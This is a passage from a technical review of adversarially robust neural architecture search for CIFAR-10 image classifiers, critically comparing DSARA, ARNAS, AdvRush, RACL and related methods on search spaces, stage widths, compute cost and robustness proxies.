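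At the usual widths, a separate last cell makes little difference. Going from A-A-A to A-A-R lowers clean accuracy by 0.17 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.54 points, and with 10,000 test images both changes could easily be due to chance. The A-A-R space contains every A-A-A network of the same widths, so the small drop in clean accuracy must come from the search or from chance.

Width has a larger effect. With A-A-R held fixed, changing the widths from 1-2-4 to 1-2-2 adds 2.9 points of clean accuracy and 3.5 of robust accuracy. The table lacks a row for A-A-A at 1-2-2, which would show whether the narrower last stage is enough without a second cell type.

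The gains Ou and colleagues report over the usual space, 2.23 points of clean accuracy and 2.78 of robust accuracy, also disagree with their table, where the first and last rows differ by 2.76 and 4.05. The ARNAS paper has the same six rows and the same discrepancy. All the accuracies match to two decimals even though DSARA searches in two phases with a perturbation budget of 2/255 and ARNAS searches in one phase with 8/255, so the ARNAS paper can't count as a replication of the DSARA paper.

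### Switching the new space on and off

Another experiment compares the usual space with the new one under two search objectives. One uses only the adversarial loss. The other is the full DSARA method, which later balances it against the clean loss. Each entry gives clean accuracy and then PGD-20 accuracy:

| Search objective | Usual space | DSARA space |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss only | 83.51% / 53.98% | 85.23% / 53.99% |
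| Full method | 83.16% / 51.82% | 85.92% / 55.87% |

The new space improves clean accuracy by 1.7 points with the simpler objective but leaves robustness almost unchanged. With the full method, it improves clean accuracy by 2.8 points and robustness by 4.1.

Part of that larger gain comes from a weak starting point. In the usual space, the full method found a network that was 2.2 points less robust than the one the simpler search had found (51.82% versus 53.98%). Ou and colleagues suggest that their search strategy may need to be combined with their space, but results may also vary this much between searches. Either way, 51.82% underestimates what the usual space can offer.

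The same is true of clean accuracy. The network found by AdvRush, an earlier robust search in the DARTS space, reached 85.59% in the same set of experiments. If the best network found is used to estimate each upper bound, the new space raises the bound on clean accuracy from 85.59% to 85.92% and the bound on robust accuracy from 53.98% to 55.87%. The first difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The second is larger, and a single network in the new space reaches both of the higher figures, while the two lower figures come from different networks. These results still support the claim that the new space has higher bounds, but the gains are much smaller than the ablation suggests.

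### How much extra computation the new space uses

The new networks also require more computation per image. Most of the weights in a separable convolution mix channels, so the number of parameters in a stage grows roughly with the square of its width. Each weight acts at every position of the feature map, so the FLOPs grow with the area of the map times the square of the width. The feature maps in the second and third stages have 1/4 and 1/16 the area of those in the first.

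For DARTS, these rules give

$$36^2 + 72^2 + 144^2 = 27{,}216 \quad\text{and}\quad 36^2 + \tfrac{72^2}{4} + \tfrac{144^2}{16} = 3{,}888 .$$

For ARNAS, they give

$$64^2 + 128^2 + 128^2 = 36{,}864 \quad\text{and}\quad 64^2 + \tfrac{128^2}{4} + \tfrac{128^2}{16} = 9{,}216 .$$

The units are arbitrary, but the ratios are useful:

| | DARTS | ARNAS | Reported ratio | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
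| Parameters | 3.3 million | 4.5 million | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| FLOPs | 547 million | 1.27 billion | 2.32 | 2.37 |

The prediction does not depend on which operations the searches selected, so width accounts for nearly all of the difference in computation. In DARTS, each stage does about a third of the computation. In ARNAS, the first two stages do 44% each and the last does 11%. Narrowing the last stage saves many parameters but little computation because its maps are small, and using those parameters in the earlier stages adds a lot of computation because their maps are large.

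Ou and colleagues give a different explanation, in which parameters are proportional to the sum of the channel numbers and FLOPs to their product. The sums are 252 for DARTS and 320 for ARNAS, a ratio of 1.27, and the products have a ratio of 2.81. Both fit less well than the squares. The explanation also fails when every width doubles, because parameters would then double and FLOPs would grow eightfold, but both actually grow roughly fourfold.

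Ou and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation and infer that FLOPs, like parameters, affect robustness. They present the high FLOPs as further evidence that their space is effective. But if computation itself improves robustness, a comparison with networks that use half as much can't show how much the placement of cells contributes. A fairer comparison would use a DARTS network with the same FLOPs, which would have a starting width of about 55 and roughly 7.8 million parameters.

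Huang, Wang and colleagues trained a similar network with a DARTS cell, a starting width of 72 and 11 cells instead of 20. It uses about twice the computation of the standard DARTS network. At its best point during training, it had 86.55% clean accuracy and 54.23% accuracy under PGD-20. The standard DARTS network had 85.17% and 50.45% in the experiments of Ou and colleagues, and ARNAS had 85.92% and 55.87%. The comparison is rough because the training recipes differ and the wider DARTS network's robust accuracy had dropped to 49.44% by the end of training, but it suggests that extra computation could explain a good part of ARNAS's advantage.

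The width ablation has a related problem, because Ou and colleagues don't give the starting width of the 1-2-4 networks. If it was also 64, those networks did worse despite having a third more FLOPs than the 1-2-2 network, which would be good evidence for a narrow last stage. If they reduced the starting width to keep the parameter count constant, the 1-2-4 networks had only a little over half the FLOPs of the 1-2-2 network.

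### Depth and width in each stage

Experiments on hand-designed networks separate the effect of shape from that of computation more clearly. Huang, Wang and colleagues started from WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with three stages of five residual blocks. Each block has two convolutions and a skip connection around them. The "10" is a widening factor that multiplies base widths of 16, 32 and 64, so the stages have 160, 320 and 640 channels, again in the 1-2-4 pattern.

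They first varied depth, giving each of the three stages 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks, and adversarially trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10. Parameter count was a poor predictor of robustness. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, PGD-20 accuracy differed by up to about 6 percentage points, and some of these networks were more robust than some with over 80 million. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The most robust network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks and half as many parameters as the standard network, which ranked 45th.

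Width had a similar effect. Narrowing either of the first two stages reduced robustness, but narrowing the last one improved it, up to a point. The best setting had widening factors of 10, 10 and 4, which give 160, 320 and 256 channels. Removing the last stage made the network about 2 points less robust than the standard one.

The 10-10-4 network had 87.00% clean accuracy and 54.99% accuracy under PGD-20. WRN-34-12, a conventional network with a widening factor of 12 in every stage, had 87.20% and 53.09%, with about four times as many parameters and, by the calculation above, twice the FLOPs. Distributing width better therefore improved robustness with less computation and almost the same clean accuracy.

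Doubling the three factors to 20, 20 and 8 produces WRN-34-R, which became a common reference network for robustness. Huang, Wang and colleagues compared it with WRN-34-12 because the two have similar numbers of parameters, 68 and 66 million. WRN-34-R was both more accurate and more robust, with 87.85% accuracy on clean images and 55.35% under PGD-20. However, it needs twice as many FLOPs as WRN-34-12, just as ARNAS needs more than DARTS.

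Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, provide a comparison at similar FLOPs. They trained all three of these networks with TRADES:

| Network | Parameters | FLOPs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 million | 9.6 billion | 84.93% | 51.97% |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 million | 18.6 billion | 85.22% | 52.63% |
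| WRN-34-R | 68.1 million | 19.1 billion | 85.80% | 53.23% |

Under AutoAttack, WRN-34-R outperforms the network with the same number of parameters by 1.3 points but the one with similar FLOPs by only 0.6 points, so about half of the gain that seemed to come from its shape came from extra computation.

Huang, Wang and colleagues also narrowed the last stage of their wide DARTS network from 288 channels to 116 and left the other stages unchanged. This reduced the parameters from 6.58 to 2.53 million and lowered the FLOPs. At the best point in training, the narrowed network had higher PGD-20 accuracy than the original (55.01% vs. 54.23%) but lower clean accuracy (85.79% vs. 86.55%). At the end of training, it had higher PGD-20 accuracy (52.36% vs. 49.44%) and higher clean accuracy (87.20% vs. 86.76%). This is the most direct evidence that a narrow last stage makes a cell-based network more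 robust, though the effect on clean accuracy is less certain.

### Why the last stage might be different

The explanation of Huang, Wang and colleagues relies on the Lipschitz constant, which is smaller for smoother networks. They show that for a network of $n$ layers with random, normally distributed weights, the expected constant is at most

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} \big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}} + \sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j ,$$

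where $h_j$ is the width of layer $j$ and $\sigma_j$ the standard deviation of its weights. Wider layers increase every factor they appear in, and additional layers add factors. Capacity helps a network fit attacked images, but it also allows the output to change more.

The formula treats all layers alike, so it can't explain why only the last stage benefits from being narrower. It also gives only an upper limit on the constant, and a higher limit need not mean a higher constant. Huang, Wang and colleagues therefore measured how much the outputs of trained networks changed under attack. Narrowing the first stage made that stage's outputs more stable but not those of the whole network. Narrowing the second stage stabilised the whole network but did not improve clean or robust accuracy. The gain in stability outweighed the loss of capacity only in the last stage. They conjecture that this stage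 has the most direct influence because it is closest to the output.

The training method also affects how much width helps. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) compares wide residual networks trained with different strengths of regularisation, which penalises changes in the output under attack. At a strength of 6, increasing the widening factor of WRN-34 from 5 to 10 lowered its PGD accuracy slightly, from 54.50% to 54.23%. At a strength of 18, the same increase raised it from 55.21% to 56.29%. Training settings that suit a narrow network can therefore make a wider one look less robust than it could be.

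### Later work on stage design

Huang, Lu and colleagues repeated the search for a good shape on a larger scale, with 343 combinations of depth and 512 of width. Total depth and total width did not correlate substantially with robustness, but among networks with the same number of FLOPs, robustness varied widely with how they distributed those FLOPs. The best networks had about half as many blocks in the last stage as in each of the others. Their widening factors averaged 2, 2.5 and 1 in the three stages, which gives a channel ratio of 1 : 2.5 : 2 when multiplied by the base widths.

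That is close to the pattern in DSARA. The costs below follow from the same rules as before and assume the same starting width and the same depth in every stage:

| Width pattern | Channels by stage | Parameters relative to 1-2-4 | FLOPs relative to 1-2-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1 : 2 : 4 | 100% | 100% |
| DSARA and ARNAS | 1 : 2 : 2 | 43% | 75% |
| Huang, Wang and colleagues | 1 : 2 : 1.6 | 36% | 72% |
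| Huang, Lu and colleagues | 1 : 2.5 : 2 | 54% | 94% |

The two studies of residual networks are much larger than DSARA's width ablation, and they make DSARA's 1-2-2 pattern more credible than three single networks could. They provide no evidence for the second normal cell, because every stage of their networks uses the same kind of block.

Huang, Lu and colleagues also found that for a fixed number of FLOPs, deep and narrow networks are more robust than shallow and wide ones. Their smallest network built on these rules was about as robust as WRN-34-R, with 3.8 times fewer parameters and FLOPs. After adding an improved block, they also designed a network by hand, outside the usual cell-based space, that did better than one found by searching within it. Their network reached 85.46% clean accuracy and 54.42% under AutoAttack with 5.1 billion FLOPs, compared with 84.95% and 52.90% for an AdvRush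 network enlarged to 5.0 billion FLOPs.

Similar rules hold on ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and more varied. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) sampled networks with three to six stages and divided the width of each stage by its depth. They averaged this ratio over every stage except the last, which they left out because reducing its capacity improves robustness. Clean and robust accuracy both tended to fall as the average ratio rose, although training became unstable when it was close to zero. The best range was 7.5 to 13.5, compared with 32 for ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers. Making a network deeper and narrower can therefore improve both clean and robust accuracy.

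However, good choices do not always combine well. *RobArch* (2023) reports that combining three width settings that each worked well alone made the network less robust on ImageNet. Ou and colleagues chose the best placement at 1-2-2 and then varied the widths only for that placement, so R-A-A or A-R-A might do better with other widths.

### Which operations the search chose

To see what their networks had in common, Ou and colleagues ran the search four times from different random starts and kept the top ten networks from each run. In these 40 networks, the cells of the first two stages mostly used separable convolutions, with a few dilated convolutions and skip connections. The cells of the last stage mostly used dilated convolutions, with a few separable ones and no skip connections.

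The cell names come from Ou and colleagues' explanation of this pattern. Separable convolutions have the most parameters of the candidates, and more parameters help accuracy, so the early cells are called "accurate". Dilated convolutions have fewer parameters because they fix some weights at zero. According to Ou and colleagues, this makes it harder for a change in the input to alter the output, so the late cells are called "robust".

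Dilation spreads out the nine positions of a 3×3 convolution without removing any weights. The separable convolution has more parameters because Liu and colleagues apply it twice in a row, while their code applies the dilated one once. With 16 channels, the separable convolution has 800 weights and the dilated one has 400. Two passes of a 3×3 window cover a 5×5 area, as does one dilated pass, so the dilated version covers the same area with one layer fewer. The search may have preferred a shallower last stage, which would agree with the depth experiments of Huang, Wang and colleagues.

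Those experiments fit the names of the cells less well. More parameters harmed robustness only in the last stage, although Ou and colleagues cite the experiments as evidence that more parameters harm robustness. In the first two stages, extra blocks made the network more robust, so the "accurate" cells probably contribute to robustness too. If having few parameters were enough for robustness, the last stage should favour skip connections, which have none. Ou and colleagues exclude skip connections from their explanation because these mainly speed up training.

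Some evidence links sparsity, the share of weights at or near zero, to robustness, but not against the attacks used in robust architecture search. In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 and attacked them under three distance measures. The two networks with the sparsest weights, PVTv2 and CoAtNet, were the most robust overall. However, under the per-pixel limit that robust architecture search uses, their PGD accuracies were 46.5% and 48.3%, compared with 55.2% for a wide residual network.

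The 40 networks are also weaker evidence than 40 independent networks would be, because they come from only four searches and networks from the same search are likely to resemble each other. Operation counts show which operations the search selected, which may not be the ones that make a trained network accurate or robust. A more direct test would be to swap the two normal cells of a finished network, keep the widths the same and retrain it. The R-A-A experiment did not do this, because the search designed new cells for the new positions.

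## Using the adversarial loss to choose the architecture

The search space determines which architectures a search can return, and the objective determines which of them it prefers. Ordinary DARTS prefers cells that do well on clean images. The most direct way to make it prefer robust cells is to replace the clean loss with the adversarial loss at both levels:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; L^{\text{adv}}_{\text{val}}\big(\omega^*(\alpha), \alpha\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \omega^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{\omega} L^{\text{adv}}_{\text{train}}(\omega, \alpha).$$

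The lower level is now adversarial training of the supernet. The upper level searches for the architecture whose adversarially trained weights perform best on attacked validation images.

*Neural Architecture Dilation for Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used this objective in NADAR, a method that adds a small searched network to a fixed one. Ou and colleagues use it for the first 20 epochs of DSARA, before they introduce the clean loss. They argue that it is a better guide than the indirect measures in RACL and AdvRush, which estimate how sensitive a network is to its input, because it is computed directly on attacked images. But it is computed only for the supernet, so it is also an indirect measure of the final network's robust accuracy.

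### One iteration of the search

Each iteration of DSARA's first phase takes one batch from each half of the training images:

1. Attack the training batch with 7-step PGD, holding $\omega$ and $\alpha$ fixed.
2. Update $\omega$ with the gradient of the loss on the attacked training images.
3. Attack the validation batch with 7-step PGD, using the new $\omega$.
4. Update $\alpha$ with the gradient of the loss on the attacked validation images.

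In step 4, the search treats the attacked pixels as constants, as adversarial training does when it updates the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for $\alpha$ under the same idealised conditions as for $\omega$.

In steps 1 and 3, PGD attacks the whole mixture of operations. If an edge is 52% convolution and 31% skip connection, the attack searches for input changes that make the network with this mixture misclassify. The same changes may be much less harmful to a network that has only the convolution on that edge, and others may be more harmful.

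### What the attacks cost

With 7-step PGD, each of the two updates takes eight forward and backward passes instead of one, so an iteration takes 16 passes instead of 2. The search still takes much less computation than the final training. DSARA's search lasts 30 epochs, each with 25,000 training and 25,000 validation images, which is about 12 million passes, counting each image separately. Adversarially training the final network for 200 epochs on 50,000 images takes 80 million passes, and that network is deeper and wider.

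The second-order approximation costs more. DSARA's pseudocode computes the gradient for $\alpha$ at the current weights, but Ou and colleagues use the second-order version in ARNAS. For the adversarial loss alone, let $\omega' = \omega - \xi \nabla_\omega L^{\text{adv}}_{\text{train}}(\omega,\alpha)$ be the weights after one trial step. The gradient is then

$$\nabla_\alpha L^{\text{adv}}_{\text{val}}(\omega', \alpha) \;-\; \xi\, \nabla^2_{\alpha,\omega} L^{\text{adv}}_{\text{train}}(\omega,\alpha)\, \nabla_{\omega'} L^{\text{adv}}_{\text{val}}(\omega', \alpha).$$

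The first term measures how changing the operations' shares affects the loss if the weights stay fixed. The second accounts for how the weights would change in response. For example, a larger share for a convolution changes the next update to its weights on attacked images, which changes the validation loss.

DARTS avoids computing the matrix of second derivatives by comparing the training gradient at two nearby settings of the weights. With clean images, an iteration takes five passes: one for the trial step, one for the validation loss, two for the comparison and one for the weight update. Running a new 7-step attack before each pass raises the total to 40 passes. Reusing the trial step's attacked images for the comparison reduces this to 26.

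Weaker attacks take less compute. *Effective, Efficient and Robust Neural Architecture Search* (Yue, Lin and colleagues, 2020) attacked only the training images, with a single step from a random starting point, and updated $\alpha$ on clean images. The search took 0.84 GPU days, compared with 0.60 for DARTS on the same hardware.

Li and colleagues used "free" adversarial training, which computes the gradients for the weights and the image in the same backward pass. It repeats each batch several times so that the attack can build up. With four repeats, accuracy on the attacked training images was high, but validation accuracy under PGD-20 fell to zero. With eight repeats, the two accuracies stayed close. If the attack is too weak, the search can favor architectures that aren't robust.

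### The perturbation budget during the search

DSARA searches with a budget of 2/255, then trains the final network with 8/255. ARNAS uses a budget of 8/255 for both. For a small budget, the adversarial loss is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\omega, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; L(\omega, x, y) + \varepsilon\, \|\nabla_x L(\omega, x, y)\|_1 ,$$

where the last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient over all pixel values. The budget thus sets how much weight the search gives to sensitivity relative to clean loss. At 2/255, sensitivity gets a quarter of the weight it gets at 8/255. The approximation is poor for large budgets, but a smaller budget always gives a loss closer to the clean loss.

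A smaller budget may also suit the supernet, which has only eight narrow cells and might not fit images attacked at 8/255 well. However, the best architecture at 2/255 may not be the best at 8/255. *HERCULES* describes WsrNAS, which addresses this problem by using an estimator of adversarial noise to search for robustness over a wide range of attack strengths.

DSARA and ARNAS can't show which budget is better, because the two papers report identical accuracies.

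### Conflicting results

Ou and colleagues tested the adversarial loss in the usual DARTS space, without their other changes, and compared the result with two earlier robust searches:

| Search | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS with the adversarial loss | 83.51% | 53.98% |
| AdvRush | 85.59% | 52.76% |
| RACL | 83.89% | 49.34% |

They conclude that direct adversarial search is practical and finds more robust architectures than the indirect measures do. However, the lead over AdvRush is only 1.2 points, and clean accuracy is 2.1 points lower. The lead over RACL is uncertain, because the main table of the same paper gives RACL 83.97% clean accuracy and 52.13% under PGD-20, which would reduce the lead from 4.6 points to 1.9. The lower RACL figures match those in the NADAR paper exactly, so Ou and colleagues probably took them from there.

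The comparison also lacks a clean-loss search under the same conditions. In Ou and colleagues' main table, the published DARTS cell has 85.17% clean accuracy and 50.45% under PGD-20, which suggests that the adversarial loss adds 3.5 points of robustness and lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points. But that network starts with 36 channels, and they don't give the width of the network that reached 53.98%. If it started with 64, like their final DSARA network, it would need about three times the computation. Huang, Wang and colleagues widened a DARTS network whose cell came from a clean-loss search, and it reached 54.23% at its best point in training, so extra width alone could explain the gain.

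Mok, Na and colleagues (2021), in *AdvRush*, found the opposite. They ran several adversarial searches in the same space, some after a warm-up on clean images, and adversarially trained the resulting networks:

| Parameters fitted to attacked images | Attack | Clean epochs + adversarial epochs | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | FGSM | 0 + 50 | 83.04% | 48.76% |
| α | FGSM | 0 + 60 | 82.82% | 48.41% |
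| α | FGSM | 50 + 10 | 82.78% | 46.48% |
| α | PGD | 0 + 50 | 81.13% | 46.37% |
| α | PGD | 0 + 60 | 81.87% | 46.22% |
| α | PGD | 50 + 10 | 82.26% | 46.81% |
| α and ω | PGD | 0 + 50 | 82.25% | 46.87% |
| neither (plain DARTS) | none | 60 + 0 | 84.01% | 52.03% |

Plain DARTS beat every adversarial search on both measures. The row with attacks on both $\alpha$ and $\omega$ most closely matches the search of Ou and colleagues, but its network is 7.1 points less robust than theirs. AdvRush reached 87.30% clean accuracy and 53.07% under PGD-20, both higher than Ou and colleagues report for it.

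### What could explain the difference

Mok and colleagues conjecture that the two levels of the search work against each other when one fits clean images and the other fits attacked ones. This could explain the poor results in the first six rows, where the search uses attacked images only to update $\alpha$, but not the equally poor result in the seventh, where both levels use them.

The cells are a better clue. The networks from the first six searches have only 2.1 to 3.0 million parameters, compared with 3.7 to 4.2 million for five networks that AdvRush found. Of the 16 operations in each pair of normal and reduction cells, at most two are separable convolutions, while the AdvRush networks have seven to ten. In two of the six networks, 12 of the 16 operations are pooling or skip connections, which have no weights to train.

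Yue and colleagues saw the same tendency when they added adversarial training of the weights to DARTS. The final network shrank from 3.35 to 1.37 million parameters, and its clean error after ordinary training rose from 2.59% to 8.29%. To prevent this, their full method gives no reward for shrinking the network below a set size. Adversarial search thus seems prone to choosing cells with too little capacity, although DARTS sometimes does this with clean images too.

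Several differences between the two set-ups could have let Ou and colleagues avoid such cells:

| | Ou and colleagues | Mok and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Budget in the search | 2/255 | not stated |
| Length of the search | 20 adversarial epochs, then 10 with both losses (full DSARA) | 50 adversarial epochs |
| Starting width in the search | 24 channels | probably 16, as in DARTS |
| Starting width of the final network | 64 channels for DSARA, not stated for this test | probably 36, as in DARTS |
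| Clean-loss comparison | published DARTS cell | new 60-epoch DARTS search |

The shorter search is a plausible cause, since it gives a cell less time to fill up with operations that have no weights. The smaller budget could help by keeping the adversarial loss closer to the clean loss, although Mok and colleagues may have used a small budget too. Ou and colleagues also watch test performance late in DSARA's search and return to an earlier architecture if performance drops sharply. If they did so in this experiment, they could have discarded a poor cell that Mok and colleagues would have reported, but they would also have used test results to choose the architecture.

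Training details and chance may account for much of the rest. Mok and colleagues measured 50.45% accuracy under PGD-20 for the published DARTS network, and 53.14% after increasing the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in the final training. Li and colleagues reported 44.91% for the published DARTS architecture, also after training against 7-step PGD. The highest and lowest of these figures differ by 8.2 points, more than the gap between the two adversarial searches.

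Mok and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on whether the adversarial loss helps, because they ran the clean-loss search themselves and trained the networks in the same way. However, they ran only one search per setting, and they had no particular reason to tune the clean-loss search, which they were presenting as weaker than their own method. Ou and colleagues show that an adversarial search can return a fairly robust network, but not that the adversarial loss is the reason.

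### Repeated runs and later searches

The ablation of NADAR is the closest to a repeated test, because Li and colleagues report a spread for each result. Their fixed network is a wide residual network with 87.25% clean accuracy and 45.84% under PGD-20 after adversarial training. They attached searched cells to it in three ways and adversarially trained the combined networks:

| Objective during the search | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
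|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss for the whole network | 84.19 ± 0.32% | 45.97 ± 0.18% |
| Clean loss for the fixed network, adversarial loss for the added cells | 84.79 ± 0.55% | 48.53 ± 0.33% |
| The same, with a limit on the combined network's clean loss | 85.97 ± 0.26% | 53.18 ± 0.25% |

With the adversarial loss alone, the added cells barely changed robustness and lowered clean accuracy by three points. This is consistent with Mok and colleagues' claim that attacking images at both levels is not enough to find a good architecture. The spreads probably come from retraining the same networks rather than repeating the search, so they may understate how much the results vary. Another table in the same paper gives 49.63%, rather than about 53%, for what appears to be the full method's network, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

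Ou and colleagues did run ARNAS from four random starts, but they used the runs to count operations and didn't report how accuracy varied.

Other methods use attacked images to score separate candidates instead of computing a gradient for $\alpha$. RobNet adversarially trains one supernet, takes candidates from it, fine-tunes each for a few epochs and measures its accuracy under attack. This avoids choosing an operation by its share in a mixture, but every candidate needs its own fine-tuning and attack. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) covers searches that keep and alter the best candidates over many generations. One of them, NERO-Net, scores each candidate by its clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack, but does not use adversarial training during the search. Each candidate therefore takes less compute to train, but the search selects for robustness after ordinary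 training, which may favour different architectures from those that do best after adversarial training.

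## Cheaper measures of robustness used in the search

Attacking every batch makes an architecture search several times slower, and it is not clear that the adversarial loss leads to better architectures. Several methods therefore use a robustness proxy, a quantity that is cheaper to compute than robust accuracy or easier to differentiate. A typical search keeps the two levels of DARTS and adds the proxy $P$ to the clean validation loss in the upper one, with a weight $\gamma$:

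$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(\omega^*(\alpha), \alpha\big) + \gamma\, P\big(\omega^*(\alpha), \alpha\big).$$

An approximation of the loss near an image $x$ shows what a proxy might measure. For a small change $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. An attacker gains little if the slope $g$ and the curvature $H$ are both small.

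### Slope: the Jacobian norm in DSRNA

The Jacobian of a network contains the derivative of every class score with respect to every pixel value. If an attacker can change each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$, the score of class $k$ changes by at most about $\varepsilon\|J_k\|_1$, where $\|J_k\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute derivatives of that score. *DSRNA* (Hosseini, Yang and Xie, 2021) averages this quantity over classes and validation images and searches for architectures with a low average.

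The limit is exact for a linear classifier. For a deep network, it resembles the adversarial loss at a small budget, which is roughly the clean loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute loss gradients. Searching with the Jacobian norm is therefore close to a direct adversarial search with a weak attack, except that the norm uses the gradients of the class scores instead of the loss.

A CIFAR-10 network has 10 scores and 3,072 inputs, so its Jacobian has 30,720 entries per image. Hosseini and colleagues use random projections to avoid computing all of them, with only one backward pass for each random combination of scores. Each edge of the supernet outputs a weighted mixture, so the resulting estimate is differentiable with respect to $\alpha$. The search takes 0.4 GPU days.

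One weakness is that the norm depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by 1,000 divides the norm by 1,000 without changing any decision. The clean loss limits this effect, because very small scores give low-confidence predictions and a high loss.

### Curvature: AdvRush

The evidence for penalising curvature first came from fixed architectures. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss around images. Penalising curvature directly while training the weights made networks about as robust as adversarial training did. AdvRush applies a similar penalty to $\alpha$ and trains the weights on clean images only.

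Mok and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that links the worst loss under attack to the largest eigenvalue of $H$, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most. The theorem assumes that the networks have the same clean loss and that the gradient points in this direction, but the architectures in a search may not meet either assumption. A network whose loss rises steeply in a straight line is easy to attack, even though its loss has no curvature.

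For one CIFAR-10 image, $H$ has about 9.4 million entries. AdvRush avoids computing them by comparing the gradient at two points:

$$P = \big\|\nabla_x L(x + h z) - \nabla_x L(x)\big\|, \qquad z = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)}{\|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|} .$$

If the loss is linear between the two points, the gradients there are equal, so the penalty is zero. Mok and colleagues set $h$ to 1.5. Since $z$ has length 1 and spreads evenly over 3,072 values, the step changes each value by $1.5/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.027$, or about 7/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The second point is therefore an FGSM example. This means AdvRush attacks its validation images, but with a single step and only in the last 10 of its 60 epochs. The first 50 epochs are ordinary DARTS, because the loss surface of a randomly initialised supernet contains no useful information.

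After adversarial training against 7-step PGD at 8/255, the AdvRush network had 50.05% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.52% for P-DARTS, the best network from a search for clean accuracy alone. AdvRush also beat the network from a plain 60-epoch DARTS search, which is a closer control, by 3.3 percentage points on clean images and 1.0 under PGD-20.

Varying the weight of the penalty gives a more direct test of whether curvature matters:

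| γ | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 85.65% | 52.70% |
| 0.005 | 85.68% | 52.93% |
| 0.01 (default) | 87.30% | 53.07% |
| 0.02 | 83.15% | 53.42% |
| 0.1 | 83.03% | 53.67% |

Robustness rises with $\gamma$, as the theory predicts, but a hundredfold increase adds only one point. The high clean accuracy at the default $\gamma$ looks like an unusually good search result, since halving $\gamma$ lowers it by 1.6 points and doubling $\gamma$ lowers it by 4.2.

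Gradient masking can also make a network look robust by this proxy. If a network is so confident that the gradient of its cross-entropy loss rounds to zero at both points, the penalty is also zero. The result under AutoAttack makes gradient masking an unlikely explanation for the final AdvRush network's robustness.

### How loose a bound on the whole network can be

Slope and curvature describe the loss close to one image, whereas a Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change relative to a change in any input. For a linear layer with weight matrix $W$, using Euclidean distance, this constant equals the spectral norm of $W$, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch any vector. Multiplying the spectral norms of successive layers gives an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant.

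Take a network with two linear layers:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both have a spectral norm of 3, so the limit for the network is 9. If the input changes by (0.1, 0), the output can change by at most 0.9. The first layer turns the change into (0.3, 0), and the second turns that into (0.15, 0). The product $W_2W_1$ multiplies every vector by 1.5, so the limit is six times the true factor. The limit is too high because it assumes that both layers stretch the same direction, when they stretch different ones. With ten such pairs in a row, the limit is about 3.5 billion and the true factor is about 58.

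A loose limit would still be useful if it ranked networks correctly, but it may not. Suppose each layer of another network doubles its input. Its limit of 4 is exact. A search that minimises the limit would select this network over the first one, even though this network amplifies changes by a factor of 4 and the first by only 1.5.

### RACL: spectral norms as a constraint on α

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures*, extend this product to a supernet. RACL gives each operation a share $\alpha$ and each connection into a node a share $\beta$, and estimates the Lipschitz constant of the loss as

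$$\lambda \;\le\; C \prod_{\text{cells}}\; \prod_{\text{nodes } j}\; \sum_{i<j} \beta^{(i,j)} \sum_{o} \alpha_o^{(i,j)} \lambda_o ,$$

where $C$ collects the parts that do not depend on the cells. The constant $\lambda_o$ is 1 for a skip connection or max pooling and 0 for the zero operation. For average pooling with stride $S$ it is $1/\sqrt{S}$, and for a convolution it is the spectral norm of the weights.

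Power iteration estimates the spectral norm without a full matrix decomposition. It multiplies a random vector by $W$ and then by $W^\top$, rescales the result, and repeats, which turns the vector towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. For the matrix $W_1$ above and the starting vector (1, 1), one round gives a vector proportional to (9, 0.25), which $W_1$ stretches by a factor of 2.999.

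RACL holds the spectral norms fixed while it updates $\alpha$, so the derivative for each operation is simple. Suppose an edge is 52% convolution, 31% skip connection and 17% max pooling, and the convolution has a spectral norm of 4. The edge contributes 0.52 × 4 + 0.31 + 0.17 = 2.56, and moving any share from the convolution to the skip connection lowers the total. The constraint therefore favours operations without weights whenever the convolutions have norms above 1. Only the classification loss stops the search from choosing cells with too little capacity. Such cells weakened several direct adversarial searches.

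The formula is also not a true upper limit. It multiplies the factors of all nodes in a cell as if they formed a chain, but a cell also has parallel paths. If each of four nodes had a factor of 0.5, the formula would give $0.5^4 = 0.0625$ for the cell, but the first node feeds directly into the cell's output and can pass on half of a change in the inputs. The formula also omits the normalisation layers, which rescale each channel.

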